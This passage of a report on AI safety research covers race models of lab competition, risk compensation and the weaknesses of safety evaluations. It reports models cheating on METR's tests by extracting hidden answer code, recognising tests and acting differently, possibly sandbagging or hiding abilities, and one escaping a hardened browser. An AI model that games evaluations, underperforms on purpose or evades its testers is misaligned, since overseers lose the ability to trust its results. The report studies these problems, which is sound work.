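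Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if someone pays part of one lab's computing bill. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favored lab can take more care. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a lab that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rival. The rival takes less care in order to keep up, and the favored lab may not improve its own safety enough to compensate. The case for helping the more worried lab is stronger if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

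A safety researcher who joins a cautious lab may have an effect similar to a subsidy's if her work also improves the lab's products. The comparison is loose, since a lab can spend a subsidy on anything, while much of her work would go directly into safety. Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many sets of values and checked that the patterns held, but they didn't prove their results in general.

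The number of labs also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects that succeeding would leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than that number.

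Gan gets a similar result when each new lab brings its own computing power. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. People who start a new lab to do safety research would therefore need to make a large safety gain just to offset the extra competition.

### When safety progress slows the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the most hopeful result about safety research. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises steadily. There is no danger unless either firm goes above the threshold, in which case both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can *race*, developing at top speed, or *pace*, staying at the threshold as it rises.

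In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rises quickly, firms that stay at the threshold still improve their products quickly, so they have less to gain by racing.

Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is a constant, λ. The firms can sustain pacing only if

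λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × (α − β),

and they can both keep racing only if

λ ≤ (1 − *g*) × α.

Between these limits, either racing or pacing can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.4, the firms can't sustain pacing when safety progresses at half their top speed. At 70 percent they might race or pace, and at 90 percent racing is no longer stable.

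Research that makes it less dangerous to go above the threshold has the opposite effect, because it lowers λ. Suppose that safety progresses at half of top speed and λ is 0.6, so the firms can pace and avoid the danger altogether. If research lowers λ to 0.4, they can no longer pace, so they race and face a risk they had avoided, which more than cancels the safety gain from the research.

This reversal can happen only if the firms were already pacing. If they were racing, a lower λ makes the race less dangerous. The distinction is similar to the one between a high and a low *q*, since research can destroy only restraint that exists. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but they didn't agree to hold AI at a safe level, so there is currently little mutual restraint for a better safeguard to undermine.

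Under this model, different kinds of safety research may also affect competition differently. A classifier that limits the damage from an AI model nobody fully controls mainly lowers λ, while a method that lets developers reliably control more capable AI models raises the threshold. Many projects would do both, and it may be hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favorable result than Gan partly because their firms have a safe way to grow. In Gan's model, knowledge reduces the hazard but never removes it, so a lab can't keep improving without risk. It isn't clear which model is closer to real AI development. Developers may be able to identify how capable an AI can safely be at helping with known weapons, but nobody has shown how to do the same for loss of control.

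To sustain pacing, the firms also need to see each other's progress. A firm that can build a more capable model in private has more reason to cheat, because it can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is moderate, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Real labs can change course from month to month. They also keep powerful models in-house, so outside evaluators who report on those models might make mutual restraint easier.

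All of this assumes the firms know the size of the risk. Neither firm pays for safety progress or can change its speed, so the model doesn't explain where the research comes from.

### How people respond to risk in a race

The firms in these models calculate their interests correctly, but real companies may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the task, and the main analysis covers 338.

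Players competed in pairs, each running a company developing a new technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafely risked losing everything earned in the game. For someone who always played unsafely, this risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

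Players chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time overall. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis added afterwards. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the four versions of the analysis that included race position, and only barely. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

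The experiment gives better evidence that players responded to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development roughly doubled after the opponent had done so. This result is still uncertain, because the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people take more risks.

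The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much safety people gave back. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and 64 percent of the time when it was 10 percent. A winner who played unsafely at these average rates would face a risk of 33.5 percent in the more dangerous game and 6.4 percent in the safer one. If players had chosen unsafe development no more often in the safer game, the risk there would have been 5.6 percent. They therefore gave back only about 3 percent of the safety gain.

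Other differences between the two groups may have affected this comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and more than two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. Players in both groups risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in the race.

### What happened with seat belts

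*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The best-known dispute about it concerns cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied American traffic deaths after the government required seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features. Peltzman estimated that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, had cancelled virtually all of this gain. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did.

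Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reached a different conclusion in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Using data on how many people in each state wore seat belts, they found that wearing them reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

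Cohen and Einav's evidence on seat belts is stronger than Peltzman's because they could measure belt use directly and compare states whose laws changed at different times. Peltzman studied a package of safety features, mostly through national trends that many other things could have affected. His result shows that a complete offset is possible in principle, but the later study gives little reason to expect one whenever something becomes safer.

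Labs may give back more of a safety gain than drivers do. A driver who speeds saves a few minutes and doesn't force anyone else to speed, but a lab that releases a model early may win customers from its rivals, which gives them a reason to release early too.

On the other hand, an AI safeguard mostly protects people outside the lab, whereas a seat belt protects the person who decides how fast to drive. The labs in Gan's model speed up after a safety gain because they had been holding back for fear of a catastrophe. Safety research wouldn't speed up a company that never took the danger into account, unless the research also improved its products or led outsiders to relax their limits on it.

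## Are the methods good enough to be better than none?

The calculations about competition start from a safety gain that research has already produced, but whether research produces one depends on its methods. A poor test can be worse than no test if it gives people *false assurance*, which is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence doesn't justify, and someone acts on it.

### When a weak test does harm

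In an invented example, 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and each dangerous one does 1 unit of harm if a lab releases it without safeguards. Safeguards prevent 80 percent of that harm. A test catches half of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A lab that uses the test withholds every model that fails.

| What the lab does | Harm from 100 models |
|---|---|
| No test, safeguards on every model | 2 units |
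| Test, safeguards on every model that passes | 1 unit |
| Test, no safeguards on models that pass | 5 units |
| No test, no safeguards | 10 units |

A lab that knows the test misses half of the dangerous models will keep its safeguards, so the test halves the harm. If the lab thinks the test is nearly perfect and drops its safeguards, the harm rises from 2 units to 5. But a lab that would never have used safeguards does less harm with the test than without it, however much it trusts the result. False assurance is therefore a smaller worry if labs will deploy carelessly anyway, because they have less caution to lose.

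To avoid this harm, a method's users must know how often it is wrong. The method must also be able to show that a model is dangerous when it is. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was unlikely to find the aircraft unsafe, because the people who prepared it treated it as paperwork. Finally, the result must arrive before the decision it is meant to inform, which is hard when testers get only days.

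### What 10,000 clean tests can show

The error is easiest to calculate for the simplest method, which is to try the model many times and count the failures. If the model fails with probability *f* on each use, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

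(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *f* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*fn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *f* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail 30,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once a day, a tester would need 300 million tests without a failure, which would take nine and a half years at one test a second. A lab can run many tests at once, but it also has to judge 300 million answers, and a judging program that misses some failures will make the failure rate look lower than it is.

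The 30,000 failures are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Publishing this limit gives outsiders accurate information. If a lab says only that its model passed 10,000 tests, they may think the model never fails.

The limit is also less alarming for some dangers than for others. An agent might exceed its authority during any task, so all 100 million daily uses count. But if only one request in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, the model receives 1,000 such requests a day. If it passed ten thousand tests on such requests, we could expect at most about one failure every three days. That is still too many if each failure could lead to mass harm, although most people who get a dangerous answer can't do much with it.

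All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A tester learns much less from 10,000 versions of the same question than from 10,000 different ones. But because a model's answers vary, repeating a question can reveal harmful answers that a single try would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

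A program decided which answers were harmful, and the results depend heavily on its accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer to about 63 percent of requests even if the model never failed. The difference between Llama and Olmo suggests that the program wasn't making that many mistakes, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

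### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running hundreds of millions of tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many answers to be as accurate.

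Other methods reach rarer failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the failure and apply the same kind of correction, which let them estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events they tested on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on frontier models is unknown. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of their sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

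All three methods use the model's internal workings, so an outside evaluator who can only send it requests can't apply them. They also estimate the risk from only one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. So a lab also needs to know how the risk varies across the requests people will send.

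Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation. They call the chance that a request produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. A lab that tries more requests will tend to find worse ones, and the method uses the worst results of a small test to predict the worst results of a large deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each request in a test set of, say, 1,000 requests.
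2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*), and plot the score against the logarithm of how rare such a request is.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in 10^6 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's straight-line assumption, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 would work about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

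Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

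Underestimating a model's failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it because an underestimate can produce false assurance. The worst underestimate is zero, which some methods return when they find no failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimation methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when an estimate is zero.

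The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same mixture as real ones, but attackers adapt to whatever works and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The forecasts also assume that the line, which depends on only ten points, stays straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over increases of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, though checking this would take the large number of tests that the method is meant to avoid.

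Most of their experiments also measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier than judging whether full answers would be useful. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases. That is accurate enough to help a lab decide where to look for problems, but a lab that based release decisions on such forecasts alone would often be wrong.

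### A trial with laboratory novices

Even a perfect count of dangerous answers wouldn't show how much those answers help someone who wants to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that set out to measure this for biology, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

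The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

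The people with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

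Other results were more favorable to AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

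The trial's design prevented several mistakes. Four novices completed the sequence with AI, which could have caused alarm if there had been no comparison group to show that five completed it without AI. The people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't switch to cell growth when it gave a more striking result.

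The trial also showed that cheaper tests had been misleading. Frontier models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may not know which questions to ask or recognise a wrong answer, and video is better than text at showing how to handle cells.

But this rigor took time. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 only in August. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session and after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a lab that waited for a trial like this before each release would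 often approve a model that was about to become outdated.

The trial is more useful for calibrating tests that are quicker to run. If a model scores well on written virology questions but gives novices little help in a laboratory, evaluators learn how much to trust the written scores. They would still need to repeat the comparison as models improve, because a later model might help with the steps at which these participants failed.

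### METR's three values for one model

Faster tests can fail to produce a usable answer. One of METR's main measures is a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate depended on how it counted the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

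| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they're in boots. METR didn't treat any of the three values as a robust measurement.

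Time horizon estimates can also change a great deal when no model is cheating. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, its estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5, although the models were the same.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator is a weaker check on a developer when it has to rely on the developer's own scores. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

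The post appeared 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. METR had tested the final version of the model, so OpenAI probably had little time to change it in response to METR's findings.

METR finds the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide it. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish an honest model from one that is good at evading detection. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

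### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models taking tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

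Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, and a model might have that ability without acting on it. They also found that the scores depend partly on which model produced the records of real use, and that questions that reveal the ability in one model can fail to reveal it in another. They corrected for both problems. Despite these limitations, tests clearly contain clues that real use doesn't.

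Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In another experiment it cites, researchers changed how readily models complied with harmful requests by manipulating internal signals linked to this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can be misleading unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A model may recognize a test, mention it, or act differently because of it, and doing one doesn't mean it will do the others.

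Clean tests can also be weaker evidence than they appear if the model recognises them. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never fails those. Only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests then provide any evidence about real use, so the limit on daily failures rises from 30,000 to 300,000. If the model recognises every test, even 300 million clean results provide no evidence about real use.

Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions have no consequences, or hide an ability by deliberately doing poorly. In tests of whether a model *can* do something dangerous, success is more reliable evidence than failure, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser, but a model that fails may not have tried.

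### Time pressure and saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic described several of these difficulties in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a part on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", it reported that its staff had used the model to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use such work to hide its abilities. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals and didn't think the risk was significant. But it warned that, because development schedules were so compressed, staff might accept software changes they didn't fully understand.

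The card describes tests that had stopped being useful, though it doesn't say that Anthropic skipped any for lack of time. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. When every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show which is more dangerous.

Anthropic had a similar problem deciding whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of those surveyed thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

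A survey of 16 people is weak evidence even if they are all good judges. If 17 percent of similar employees disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have a 5 percent chance of including none of them. The 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

Anthropic acknowledged that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", and it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage that met the standard for a model above the threshold. In this it behaved like the careful lab in the invented example, which keeps its protections because it knows the test may have missed something. But Anthropic published the report only after the launch, too late for outsiders to object to the release.

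### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

An older criticism is that many safety benchmarks didn't measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models an overall capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the capability score and the safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order.

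| Benchmark | Intended measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Performance with limited human supervision | 88.8% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Performance with limited human supervision | 77.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks | −31.4% |
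| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A lab could therefore raise its scores on several "safety" benchmarks just by training a larger model, and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues found that people couldn't reliably guess which benchmarks had this problem. RMS calibration error and the Brier score both measure calibration, for example, but the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with the models' accuracy. The researchers also caution that a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

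Ren and colleagues' results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and labs have changed their testing since. The study found GPQA in use as a benchmark for supervising AI, but the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists it among the capability results. The tests that determined the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly looked for dangerous capabilities, so a more capable model gets a more worrying result. OpenAI also reported Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which didn't rise with capability in the 2024 study. The criticism therefore applies less to the tests behind those restrictions than to a general claim that newer models score better on safety.

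### What a flawed test is still good for

Supporters of catastrophic-risk research can answer that all tests have errors, and that a flawed test still provides information if people know its limits. Suppose again that 10 percent of models are dangerous and a test catches half of them, but it now also wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models. Failing the test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 36 percent, while passing lowers it only to about 6 percent.

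A test like this is much better at justifying caution than at justifying a release, as are many tests of frontier models. When Astra escaped from a hardened browser, OpenAI learned for certain that it could. But when testers fail to get useful weapons advice from a model, that doesn't prove the model can't give it. They may have prompted it badly, or it may have recognised the test.

The reply works only if whoever makes the decision sees the limitations. METR clearly stated the limitations of its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone could easily quote the 11.3-hour figure without them. Evaluators can make this less likely by publishing an upper bound on the risk, such as 30,000 failures a day, instead of a pass mark.

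By the three requirements, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Is its error known? | Can it produce bad news? | Can it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make a model do something dangerous | Only when they succeed | Yes | Usually |
| Many repeated tests, with a stated limit | Yes, if they resemble real use | Yes, unless the model recognises them | Yes, for common failures |
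| Forecasts from the worst test results | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates from altered models | On small models | Yes | Unknown for frontier models |
| Randomised trial with novices | Yes | Yes, if it is large enough | Rarely |
| Time horizon of a model that cheats | Yes, and it is too large | Not reliably | Yes |
| Survey of a lab's own staff | No | Yes, but staff may be biased | Yes |

Attempts to find dangerous capabilities are better than no testing when they succeed, and repeated tests are better than none for failures that are fairly common and that the model doesn't hide. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues are good enough to use as a warning system, but not to prove that a failure is too rare to matter. A randomised trial gives the best evidence on how much AI helps people, but its results usually come too late to be useful for the model tested.

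None of these methods can yet show that a frontier model used 100 million times a day is safe from rare or hidden failures. A lab that wants to release such a model can still use the methods to choose its safeguards. The danger of false assurance is greatest when the lab removes safeguards because of a clean result.
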